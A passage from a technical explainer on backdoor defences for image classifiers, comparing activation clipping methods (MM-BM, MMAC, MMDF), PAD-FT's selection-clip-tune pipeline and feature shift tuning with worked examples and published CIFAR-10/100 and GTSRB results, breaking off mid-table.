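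With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.8%, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.6%. A trigger that brightens a single pixel still succeeded 9.0% of the time, or 2.4% with 500 clean images per class. Wang and colleagues clipped only the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers of ResNet-18, which have 256 filters in total. The method therefore had to find only 256 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts about 11 million, which helps explain why so few images were enough.

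MM-BM took about 25 seconds on an RTX 3090. Each step takes roughly two units of computation per image, one for the forward pass and one for propagating gradients back through the layers to the bounds. The weights stay fixed, so they need no gradients. Tuning the last layer takes about one unit per image, or almost none if the features are stored, so clipping could easily account for more of PAD-FT's computing time than the fine-tuning that follows.

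### MMAC: limiting the margin directly

MM-BM penalises large bounds, although the theory behind it concerns large margins. Its successor, MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), penalises the margins themselves. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, keep the first part of the loss and replace the second with

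λ · (1 / KJ) Σ_c Σⱼ maxₓ [ḡ_c(x; Z) − max_{k≠c} ḡ_k(x; Z)]

The expression in square brackets is the margin of class c in the clipped model. To find inputs with a large margin, MMAC starts from random-noise images and changes their pixels step by step to increase it. It does this J times for every class, with J = 50 on CIFAR-10, because different starting images can lead to different maxima. Then it adjusts the bounds to reduce these margins while preserving the logits of the clean images. MMAC alternates between finding inputs and adjusting bounds because new bounds can change which inputs have the largest margins.

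The defender doesn't have to know the target class or the form of the trigger. But the repeated searches increase the run time to 274 seconds, compared with about 25 for MM-BM.

### MMDF: comparing two models on every input

MMDF (maximum-margin defence framework) keeps the victim model and runs the clipped model alongside it. For each input, it takes the class that the victim model predicts and calculates how much clipping reduces the margin of this class:

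S = margin in the victim model − margin in the clipped model

Suppose MMAC sets the bound for feature B in the road-sign example to 0.5. The margin of "speed limit" on the triggered stop sign then falls from 4 to −1, so S = 5. On a plain stop sign, S is zero. MMDF fits a normal distribution to the values of S on the clean images and treats an input as triggered if, under that distribution, the probability of a value at least as high as its S is less than 0.5%. If the clean values had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be about 0.87.

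MMDF can reject a suspicious input or assign it the clipped model's highest-scoring class other than the one the victim model predicted. All other inputs keep the victim model's prediction, so clipping causes a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, every input must go through two networks for as long as the system is in use, and one of them still has its backdoor. PAD-FT uses neither MMAC nor MMDF.

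### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared their methods with NAD and I-BAU, among others. The table gives average attack success rates, except in the first and last rows:

| | No defence | NAD | I-BAU | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images per class | 0 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Patch | 99.4% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
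| Blended patch | 95.1% | 1.9% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 18.0% | 4.6% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| A different trigger for each image | 94.3% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 10.5% | 35.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy of a model with no backdoor | 91.4% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

The three clipping methods used 50 images per class, or 500 in total. NAD and I-BAU used more data but, unlike MM-BM and MMAC, also worked against the chessboard trigger.

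The low figures for the blended patch do not apply to the blended attack in PAD-FT's experiments. The patch is 3 by 3 pixels and blended into the image at a ratio of 0.2, whereas the trigger in PAD-FT's experiments covers the whole image.

MMDF's attack success rates look better than MMAC's partly because MMDF rules out the target class when it detects a triggered image that the victim model assigns to that class. The attack then cannot succeed, even if the new classification is also wrong. With the chessboard trigger, MMDF reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% but classified only 67.4% of the triggered images correctly.

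Clipping also makes clean models less accurate. In the last row, MM-BM lowers accuracy by 2.7 points and MMAC by 3.9. A defender who only suspects a backdoor may therefore lose accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. The loss varies by dataset. With five clean images per class, MMAC reduced the accuracy of clean models from 67.5% to 66.4% on CIFAR-100, but from 94.9% to 90.1% on the German road signs of GTSRB.

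### Why the chessboard survives

The chessboard trigger brightens every second pixel by 3 of 255 levels, which is practically invisible. It changes many activations, but each only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared the largest activations in each filter and found that they were only slightly higher for images with the trigger than for clean images.

Clipping can miss a trigger that spreads its effect over many units. In the earlier example, one unit exceeded its bound by 7, and clipping lowered the target logit by 5.6. A trigger could add the same 5.6 to the logit by raising 100 units by 0.07 each, with the same weight of 0.8 (100 × 0.07 × 0.8 = 5.6). If these activations rise from 1.5 to 1.57 and the bounds are at 2.5, clipping removes nothing. Bounds low enough to reduce the trigger's effect would also clip a large share of the ordinary activations.

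MM-BM therefore had little effect on the chessboard attack, which still succeeded 81.8% of the time. More data helped only partly. In the earlier *MM-BD* experiments, the success rate was still 53% with 500 clean images per class. On GTSRB it was 78%. The detector MM-BD usually recognised the same attack, since the target class has an abnormal margin even when no single activation stands out.

MMAC, which limits the margin directly, reduced the average attack success rate to 26.2%, but the standard deviation was 36.5 points, so it evidently worked on some models and failed on others. It did worse when the attacker poisoned images from only one class, with an average attack success rate of 58.0%.

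Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about MMAC, controls the training, and penalises triggered images whose activations exceed the bounds. In the most extreme setting, the patch attack still had a success rate of 53.1% after MMAC, but the victim model's accuracy dropped to 77.8%, which a user would probably notice. An attacker who can only contribute data has an easier option in the chessboard attack from *MM-BD*, for which 2,000 poisoned images were enough and the victim model's accuracy stayed at 91%.

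Clipping leaves the weights unchanged, so a defender can follow it with another repair method. Wang and colleagues recommend doing so for the chessboard pattern, and PAD-FT also fine-tunes the model after clipping.

### When the clean images are not clean

PAD-FT uses the same loss as MM-BM but computes it on the 2,500 images it selected from the poisoned training set. If one of these images contains the trigger, the first part of the loss penalises clipping that removes the trigger's effect, as if that effect were normal behaviour.

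In the one-unit example, an image's pull on the bound is proportional to how far its activation exceeds the bound. At a bound of 2.5, the triggered image with an activation of 9.5 pulls 14 times as hard as the ordinary image with an activation of 3.0. Most ordinary images don't reach the bound, so they don't pull on it. A few poisoned images can therefore strongly influence the bounds that should suppress the trigger.

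The loss compares only logits, so it does not use the image's label. An ordinary labelling mistake does little harm, but a triggered image with a correct label, as in a clean-label attack, can do as much harm as one with a false label. Anyone who finds a poisoned image in the selected set should therefore remove it rather than just correct its label.

Labels matter for the accuracy requirement. If the selection within each class were random, a set of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images would contain about 125 poisoned ones at a poison rate of 10%. A 95% accuracy requirement allows 125 errors, so the algorithm could suppress the trigger completely if it classified every other image correctly. In the worst case for an attack with one target class, the set would contain 250 poisoned images. The algorithm would then have to classify at least half of them as the target class to meet the requirement, which would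 directly prevent it from removing the backdoor completely.

In the extreme case, Wang and colleagues fitted the bounds entirely on triggered images with the target label. For the patch attack, some bounds in the first layer were much higher than those fitted on clean images. The trigger depends on these larger activations. For the chessboard attack, the two sets of bounds were much more similar.

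The harm from a partly poisoned set depends on how many poisoned images it contains and which units they activate. In PAD-FT's CIFAR-10 tests, attack success rates after clipping were within about one percentage point of MM-BM's, which suggests that contamination made little difference there.

Low-loss images cause another problem even when they are all clean. They are the easiest images for the victim model, so the clipped model can still classify 95% of them correctly after losing much more accuracy on harder ones. *UNIT* checks accuracy on clean images that it does not use to fit the bounds. A defender with only a self-selected set would not gain much from splitting it this way, because both parts would consist of easy images.

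### Bounds from simple statistics

In October 2024, the PAD-FT researchers presented a method that skips the search for bounds. Xu, Gu and Sakurai, in *Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification*, record each unit's activations on the training data and set its bound to

z = μ + λσ

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and λ a number that the defender chooses. The abstract describes this as clipping during training. But the introduction and conclusion describe the repair of a finished model, and the experiments compare results before and after the defence. Actual clipping during training might work differently, because the network could adapt to the bounds and spread its response to the trigger over more units.

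The paper, which has not gone through peer review, contains one set of results, for CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1%:

| Attack | MM-BM: accuracy | MM-BM: attack success rate | Mean and deviation: accuracy | Mean and deviation: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.1% | 1.1% | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| Blended | 83.8% | 11.7% | 85.9% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 89.8% | 10.1% | 90.9% | 9.8% |

The simple formula did at least as well as the search in every case. However, the low poison rate favours it, because poisoned images raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose that a unit's clean activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that every triggered image produces an activation of 9.5, and that λ is 3. With a weight of 0.8 to the target logit, the results are:

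| Poisoned share of the data | Bound | Trigger's contribution after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 7.6 |

At a 10% poison rate, the bound is higher than the trigger's activation, so clipping has no effect. A smaller λ would lower the bound, but it would also clip more ordinary activations, and the defender doesn't know the poison rate when choosing λ.

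Another simple rule is to set each unit's bound at a fixed percentile of its activations, such as the 98th. Extreme values do not distort a percentile, but a bound at the 98th stops working once more than 2% of the images are poisoned and activate the unit strongly. Cheng and colleagues found that using the same percentile for every unit also failed against advanced attacks when they calculated it on clean images, because some units need much tighter bounds than others.

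*UNIT* therefore searches for a separate bound for each unit, much as MM-BM does. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on clean images to a weighted sum of all the bounds. The weight doubles when the drop in accuracy on separate test images stays within a set limit, and halves otherwise. The defender only has to choose this limit. Cheng and colleagues report better results than seven other defences across 14 attacks, but they used clean images equal to 5% of the training set, five times as many as MMAC used on CIFAR-10.

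### Rounding activations and other activation functions

*ACQ* (2023), short for "activation clipping and quantizing", is based on the premise that triggered images produce abnormally large or small intermediate values. A clipper keeps these values within a normal range, and a quantiser rounds them to a limited number of levels. The method needs few clean images, and one version needs none.

Rounding activations does not necessarily stop a faint trigger that affects many units. A change of 0.07 disappears in a unit if the values with and without the trigger round to the same level, but otherwise it becomes a change of a full level. Suppose the levels are 0.5 apart and the activations of the 100 units in the chessboard example are evenly spread between them. A rise of 0.07 then moves about 14 units up a full level and leaves the other 86 unchanged. The total effect on the logit is 14 × 0.5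 × 0.8 = 5.6, the same as without rounding.

Abnormally small values are less of a concern with ReLU, which never goes below zero. Other functions have no lower limit. LeakyReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. A strongly negative activation with a negative weight can raise the target logit just as a large positive one can, so the defender needs a lower bound as well:

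max(z_low, min(a, z_high))

Wang and colleagues tested this with MMAC on a ResNet-18 whose ReLUs they had replaced with LeakyReLUs (factor 0.1). The patch trigger did produce unusually large activations, both positive and negative. Applying both bounds reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 4.8% and accuracy from 92.0% to 87.2%. They tested only this attack, so it is unclear whether two-sided bounds would work better than one-sided ones against a faint trigger.

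## Fine-tuning only the last layer

In its third step, PAD-FT continues to train the last layer of the clipped model on the 2,500 selected images, while all earlier layers and the clipping bounds stay fixed. The feature extractor can therefore still respond to the trigger, so the last layer has to give less weight to whatever remains of this response. Training on the selected images does little to reduce that weight if most of them do not contain the trigger.

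### The loss and its two terms

Xu and colleagues add two terms, each with a weight of one half:

L = ½ · SCE + ½ · CR

Both terms are averages over the selected images. SCE is the symmetric cross-entropy that PAD-FT also uses to rank images. CR is a consistency term:

CR(x) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) ln pₖ(γ(x))

Here pₖ is the clipped model's probability for class k, and γ(x) is an altered copy of the image, for example a flipped or brighter one.

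The first term keeps the model accurate. Clipping changes the features of some ordinary images, so the last layer has to adapt to them. Here, unlike in the ranking, the reverse part of the symmetric cross-entropy makes a difference. With plain cross-entropy, an image pulls on the logit of its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the label. With α = 0.5 and A = −4, the strength is

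(1 − p)(0.5 + 2p)

Suppose clipping has weakened the trigger so much that the model gives a poisoned image's false label a probability of only 1%. With plain cross-entropy, this image affects the weight update about twice as strongly as an image whose label has a probability of 50%. With symmetric cross-entropy, its effect is about a third weaker than that of the other image. But if the trigger still works, the false label's probability is high, and the label affects training as a correct one would.

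The consistency term uses no labels and penalises the model for giving an image and its altered copy different probabilities. Xu and colleagues expect this to make the model more robust against backdoors, but the connection is indirect. Flipping a clean photograph doesn't add the trigger, so the term never compares a picture that has the trigger with the same picture without it. If the set includes a poisoned image with a patch in the right corner, flipping moves the patch to the left, and the term then encourages the model to predict the attacker's class for that position too.

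The term is also above zero when the two predictions agree. With two classes, it is 0.33 if both predictions are 90% to 10%, and 0.06 if both are 99% to 1%, so it can make the model more confident as well as more consistent. Xu and colleagues do not report results with only one of the two terms, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Why some weights do not change

Let φ(x) be the feature vector of an image and wₖ the last-layer weights of class k. The gradient of the loss for wₖ is

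Σᵢ cᵢₖ φ(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the tuning images. For plain cross-entropy, cᵢₖ is the error pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ divided by the number of images. With PAD-FT's loss, the coefficients cᵢₖ are different and the sum also includes the feature vectors of the altered copies, but the gradient is still a weighted sum of feature vectors.

Now take a direction u in feature space that none of these vectors contains, so that u · φ(x) = 0 for every tuning image and every copy. The gradient then has no component along u, and u · wₖ keeps its value however long the training lasts. If the trigger changes the features by Δ, it raises the target class's margin over the source class by

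(w_t − w_s) · Δ

Any part of Δ that lies along u contributes exactly as much after tuning as before.

Weight decay is the exception because it multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step. After T steps with learning rate η and decay λ, the component along u has shrunk to about exp(−ηλT) of its original size. With a typical decay of 0.0005 and 20 steps per epoch, halving the component takes about 6,900 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 140 at 0.5. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can shorten both times by a factor of about ten.

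In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied this problem in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and road signs. Some units in the last convolutional layer were active on triggered inputs but almost dormant on clean ones, so fine-tuning on clean data does little to change their weights. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the units that were least active on clean inputs until accuracy fell by about 4%. This reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. They then built an attack that puts clean and backdoor behaviour into the same units, which pruning alone does not stop.

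In PAD-FT's experiments, the tuning images probably miss few feature directions completely, because ResNet-18 has 512 features and those of 2,500 different images will usually have at least a small component in every direction. But the weights hardly change along directions in which the features of clean images hardly vary. PAD-FT also selects the images with the lowest loss, so the errors that drive the training are small unless clipping has changed the model's output considerably.

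### A two-feature example

The following hypothetical example has one source class, one target class and two features. The target's weights minus the source's weights are (−1, 3). A clean source image has the features (2, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 1).

The target margin of the clean image is −1 × 2 = −2, so the model classifies it correctly. With the trigger, the margin is −2 + 3 = +1, and the attack succeeds. Suppose clipping limits the second feature to 0.8 and tuning on clean source images changes the first weight from −1 to −1.4. The second weight stays at 3 because the second feature is zero in these images.

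| Repair | Weights | Features with the trigger | Target margin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 3) | (2, 1) | +1.0 | Succeeds |
| Clipping | (−1, 3) | (2, 0.8) | +0.4 | Succeeds |
| Tuning | (−1.4, 3) | (2, 1) | +0.2 | Succeeds |
| Both | (−1.4, 3) | (2, 0.8) | −0.4 | Fails |

Only the combination stops the attack. Clipping reduces the trigger's contribution, and tuning strengthens the evidence for the correct class.

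Tuning for longer would also stop this attack without clipping, once the first weight passes −1.5. With plain cross-entropy and a step size of 0.1, the weight reaches −1.4 after 12 steps and passes −1.5 after 17. The error shrinks as the model becomes more confident about the clean image, so each further step changes the weights less. If the trigger adds 2 to the second feature instead of 1, tuning alone needs about 500 steps, and if it adds 3, about 10,000. With clipping at 0.8, five steps are enough in all three cases, because the bound limits the trigger's contribution to 2.4 however strong the trigger is.

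A poisoned image in the tuning set can undo this. The second feature is active only in poisoned images, so no clean image counteracts their effect on the second weight. In the last row of the table, a single step on a triggered image with the attacker's label raises this weight by almost 0.1. If the selected set contains many such images, tuning can restore the backdoor.

### Results at high and low poison rates

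In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested last-layer tuning and full fine-tuning at poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clean images set aside before training. The attacks were a patch, a blended pattern, SSBA (which hides a different faint pattern in each image) and the label-consistent attack (LC), which leaves the labels correct.

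At poison rates of 10% and above, last-layer tuning reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for every attack, with an accuracy loss of at most 2.5 points. It also worked against LC at a poison rate of 5%. It removed the backdoors better than full fine-tuning and preserved more accuracy. But both methods failed against the three dirty-label attacks at poison rates of 5% and below, and against LC below 5%. The only low attack success rates in this range were for SSBA at a poison rate of 0.5%, where the attack had worked only half the time before tuning.

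At poison rates of 1% and 0.5%, last-layer tuning did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 90% before tuning and 91% afterwards. Min and colleagues saw the same difference between high and low poison rates on two larger networks and on the GTSRB road-sign dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested PAD-FT at poison rates of 5% and 10%, but no lower. In Min and colleagues' experiments, last-layer tuning worked at 10%, and 5% was the highest rate at which it failed. The two papers' results are not directly comparable, because PAD-FT clips the activations before tuning the last layer. Clipping alone was fairly effective at a poison rate of 1% in later work by the PAD-FT researchers, so PAD-FT might succeed at low rates even if tuning contributes little. However, Min and colleagues had clean images that the victim model had never seen, which should make tuning more effective than the easy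 training images that PAD-FT selects.

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) is more optimistic than the study by Min and colleagues, which was published a year later. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model removes backdoors within a few epochs when a user builds a classifier on someone else's pretrained encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning does not always work when the user instead adapts a complete pretrained model to a new task, so the paper proposes a modified procedure for that case. It also reports that the modified procedure is effective when a team wants to keep its classifier for the same task.

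### Are triggered and clean features separate?

Min and colleagues attribute the failure at low poison rates to the features. They passed half of the CIFAR-10 test set through networks with a blended backdoor and plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane with similar ones close together. At a poison rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate group next to the clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two were mixed together.

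The t-SNE plots are weaker evidence than the attack success rates, because the researchers judged the separation by eye, without a score, and t-SNE can distort distances. They could have tested the explanation more directly by training a linear classifier on the features to tell triggered images from clean target images, then measuring its accuracy on new images at each poison rate. They also don't explain why a lower poison rate should lead to more mixing.

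The finding may still be compatible with the gradient argument, according to which a trigger with features of its own should survive last-layer tuning. Triggered images can form a separate group in the plot and still share some feature directions with clean images. A cat with a trigger still looks partly like a cat, so tuning on clean cats can move the boundary far enough to put the triggered ones on the correct side. Min and colleagues also used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the last layer. At those rates, weight decay would noticeably reduce weights that clean images do not support, if they used it.

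If triggered cats have almost the same features as clean aeroplanes, a last layer that recognises the aeroplanes will also classify the cats as aeroplanes. More tuning of that layer cannot help, even with perfectly clean data and gradients that can change its weights in every direction. Last-layer tuning can fail because the tuning images do not change the relevant weights, or because no weights can separate the two groups. In the second case, the defender has to change the feature extractor.

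### Replacing the last layer

To test this, Min and colleagues first tuned only the feature extractor and kept the victim model's last layer fixed. The features changed too little, probably because training with the old last layer still favoured the old features. They then replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and tried two methods: FE-tuning, which trains only the feature extractor and keeps the random layer fixed, and FT-init, which trains both.

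| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| Patch, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| Blended, 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
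| LC, 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% |
| LC, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 22.2% |
| Average accuracy | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.8% |

All figures except those in the last row are attack success rates. FE-tuning is by far the most effective of the four methods, although it never trains the last layer. It fixes that layer at random weights, so the extractor has to change its features until the clean images fit those weights. Accuracy falls by about three points because a random layer is a poor classifier. With FT-init, the last layer can adapt to the old features, so the extractor needs to change less.

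### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues finally recommend, trains the whole network but keeps the new last layer away from the old one. It starts with random last-layer weights w and minimises

cross-entropy + α ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

w_old contains the victim model's last-layer weights, and ⟨w, w_old⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. This sum is large when the two layers point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. Without the second condition, the algorithm could lower the loss indefinitely by making w larger. FST therefore rescales w to the length of w_old after every step, so that only its direction changes.

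In the two-feature example, the opposite of the old weights is (1, −3). With these weights, the trigger lowers the target margin by 3 instead of raising it. But the clean image with the features (2, 0) now wrongly has a target margin of +2, so the cross-entropy forces the extractor to give it different features. In practice, the new weights don't have to be the exact opposite of the old ones. The defender sets the balance with α, which was 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for GTSRB and only 0.001 for the two datasets with more classes.

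Min and colleagues penalise similar weights because measuring the difference between clean and triggered features directly would require triggered images, which the defender does not have.

They tested FST mostly at poison rates of 5% and below. For the datasets with more classes, they used a Swin Transformer, a larger network already trained on ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | No defence: accuracy | No defence: attack success rate | FT-init: accuracy | FT-init: attack success rate | FST: accuracy | FST: attack success rate |
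|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 87.8% | 93.4% | 43.9% | 93.1% | 0.5% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 82.1% | 97.3% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin | 85.4% | 87.4% | 80.3% | 0.4% | 80.0% | 0.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin | 85.2% | 95.4% | 80.4% | 1.9% | 79.7% | 0.2% |

FST clearly improves on FT-init with ResNet-18, but not with the larger network, where randomly resetting the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network was almost enough to remove the backdoor. The larger network also lost more than five points of accuracy, which Min and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that tuning damages features learned during the original training on ImageNet.

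FST also worked at poison rates of 10% to 30%, where the highest attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%. With 50 clean images for tuning, the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%. The method did worse on VGG19-BN, an older type of network that ends in several linear layers. Treating only the last linear layer did not remove the backdoor. When Min and colleagues applied the penalty to all of the linear layers, the average attack success rate fell to 6.2%, but one attack designed to mix clean and triggered features still succeeded 45% of the time.

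FST needs only 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, this amounts to about 30,000 forward passes, fewer than the 50,000 that PAD-FT needs to select its images. The main obstacle to using FST is its need for clean data, as Min and colleagues note.

### Later tests of FST

Other researchers have largely confirmed that FST works at low poison rates, though not always as well as in the original experiments. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested it on six known attacks at poison rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, with a clean set equal to 2% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 6% for five of the six at every poison rate, though some of these attacks had barely worked at the lower rates even before FST. The sixth, WaveAttack, hides its trigger in the fine detail of the image. Its success rate after FST was between 5% and 14%, and accuracy fell to between 74%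 and 80%, a much larger loss than in the original experiments. FST also did less well against the patch backdoor at a poison rate of 5%, leaving an attack success rate of 5.3% where Min and colleagues had measured zero.

The three researchers also argue that fine-tuning on clean images provides too little gradient where clean data are sparse, and an attack they designed to exploit this weakness largely survived FST. Full fine-tuning can change more weights than last-layer tuning, but it has a similar problem because it still learns only from the images it has.

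Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 attacks and 17 defences, including FST, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They found that defences that work on a network's weights easily weakened attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or the features. They also built an attack, Grond, that spreads the backdoor over the whole network. In their tests, Grond resisted five fine-tuning defences, including FST, better than existing attacks did, but it requires the attacker to control training.

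Low poison rates also weaken other repair methods. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) compares several on Tiny-ImageNet and finds that at a low poison rate they fall well short of the results their developers reported at 10%. *PBP* (2024) tests last-layer tuning, FE-tuning, FT-init and FST on malware classifiers instead of image classifiers.

### Choosing the settings

A defender who trains only the last layer can keep its existing weights or replace them with small random ones. PAD-FT keeps them, which preserves accuracy but also preserves any connection between the trigger and the target class that the tuning images do not affect. Replacing the weights removes these connections. In the two-feature example, the second weight would start near zero and stay there, while clean images trained the first one. Training the new layer takes little computation because the layer is so small.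 Replacing the weights does not help if triggered and clean features overlap, since the new layer would learn to assign both to the target class. Neither the PAD-FT paper nor Min and colleagues tested a new last layer on a fixed extractor.

The defender can also replace weights selectively. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) proposes a way to find suspicious units anywhere in the network. The method makes the model unlearn clean images, records how much each unit's weights change, and uses these changes to choose which weights to reinitialise. It then fine-tunes the model on clean images with a penalty on large gradients, which should stop the backdoor from returning. The method needs a small clean set, and it is not last-layer tuning because it also changes earlier layers.

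The learning rate can be much higher for the last layer than for the whole network. Min and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.7 for the last layer and 0.01 to 0.03 for full fine-tuning. A higher rate speeds up both the training on clean images and the weight decay, but weights whose input features are zero on those images still receive no gradient from them. Stronger weight decay on the last layer is therefore a sensible addition if the defender keeps the old weights. Training restores the weights that help classify clean images, while the others continue to shrink. How strong the decay can be depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose, but the drop in accuracy is hard to judge from easy images with low loss.

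Augmentation makes the features of the tuning images more varied, so they cover more directions in feature space, but flips and brightness changes are unlikely to cover the direction of a patch or warp trigger. Adding random patches, overlays and distortions while keeping the labels would come closer if one of them happened to resemble the trigger. A defender who uses a fixed set of augmented copies can still store their features, which keeps the computation low.

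Longer training is not always safer if the feature extractor can change. Min and colleagues found that on GTSRB, the attack success rate rose again as they continued FE-tuning and FT-init, but stayed low with FST.

The defender should unfreeze more layers if the poison rate may be below about 5%, because last-layer tuning has failed at such rates even with clean data. A defender who has found a few triggered images in the training set can test the tuned model on them. If the model still assigns them to the attacker's class, tuning the last layer has not removed the backdoor. Classifying them correctly does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because the model may still respond to the trigger in other images.

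Unfreezing layers also makes it possible to activate a dormant backdoor during the repair. According to *BAN* (2024), fine-tuning on clean data fails because it does not activate the backdoor. The method therefore looks for small changes to the weights and constants throughout the network that make the model misclassify clean images, and then trains the model to give the correct label with and without these changes:

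loss = L(f(x; w, b), y) + λ L(f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), y)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to them. Changing only the last layer could not activate the second feature in the two-feature example, because the feature is zero on clean images and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. Changing an earlier layer can make the feature positive on a clean image, which gives training a gradient it can use to reduce the feature's influence.

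Unfreezing layers is riskier with a self-selected set. If the set contains triggered images with the attacker's label, full fine-tuning can rebuild the trigger's features as well as their connection to the target class. Min, Qin and colleagues showed in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) that a low attack success rate after FST does not mean these features have disappeared. A defender who plans to use FST without a clean reference set should therefore select images more carefully than in PAD-FT, for example by using Meta-Sift and checking the images by hand. Since FST worked with as few as 50 clean images, the defender can discard every doubtful image.

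## Results of the three steps combined

PAD-FT runs selection, clipping and last-layer tuning one after the other:

1. Pass every training image through the victim model, score it by symmetric cross-entropy with α = 0.5, and keep the lowest-scoring images in each class, 2,500 in total.
2. Start with very high clipping bounds and lower them by gradient descent, while keeping the logits of the selected images close to their original values.
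3. Make copies of the selected images with flips and changes in brightness and contrast. Train the last layer on the symmetric cross-entropy and the consistency term, each with a weight of 0.5.

### Twelve backdoored networks

Xu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three attacks (a patch, a blended pattern and WaNet), each at poison rates of 5% and 10%. They took the trigger patterns, learning rates and most other settings from BackdoorBench.

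The PAD-FT paper compares its method with DBD, which trains a new model, and with activation clipping on clean images, which its tables label MM-BD instead of MM-BM. It also reports results after PAD-FT's second step, before any tuning. Comparing the two clipping columns below shows the effect of replacing clean images with selected ones, and comparing the last two columns shows the effect of tuning. Each entry gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second, in percent. The averages are simple means of the six rows.

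| CIFAR-10 | No defence | DBD | Clipping, clean images | Clipping, selected images | PAD-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 92.4 / 89.5 | 68.9 / 8.9 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 85.7 / 12.4 | 82.5 / 8.4 |
| Patch, 10% | 91.8 / 93.8 | 79.9 / 6.8 | 87.3 / 28.1 | 83.3 / 28.1 | 85.3 / 6.6 |
| Blended, 5% | 93.8 / 99.3 | 67.4 / 100.0 | 85.1 / 10.1 | 85.1 / 9.6 | 81.1 / 7.4 |
| Blended, 10% | 93.7 / 99.8 | 90.1 / 7.3 | 84.6 / 29.1 | 83.0 / 28.5 | 83.4 / 6.6 |
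| WaNet, 5% | 91.5 / 100.0 | 87.0 / 5.0 | 85.8 / 13.3 | 86.4 / 13.1 | 86.0 / 10.5 |
| WaNet, 10% | 90.6 / 96.9 | 85.5 / 9.2 | 84.4 / 20.2 | 84.8 / 20.2 | 86.9 / 8.9 |
| Average | 92.3 / 96.5 | 79.8 / 22.8 | 85.5 / 18.7 | 84.7 / 18.6 | 84.2 / 8.1 |

| CIFAR-100 | No defence | DBD | Clipping, clean images | Clipping, selected images | PAD-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 69.7 / 69.32 | 62.3 / 0.30 | 63.0 / 0.21 | 66.8 / 0.17 | 60.1 / 0.12 |
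| Patch, 10% | 67.2 / 85.95 | 54.6 / 91.48 | 59.9 / 0.15 | 62.0 / 0.21 | 57.0 / 0.14 |
| Blended, 5% | 70.3 / 98.72 | 59.5 / 99.89 | 63.8 / 0.05 | 67.4 / 0.01 | 63.0 / 0.12 |
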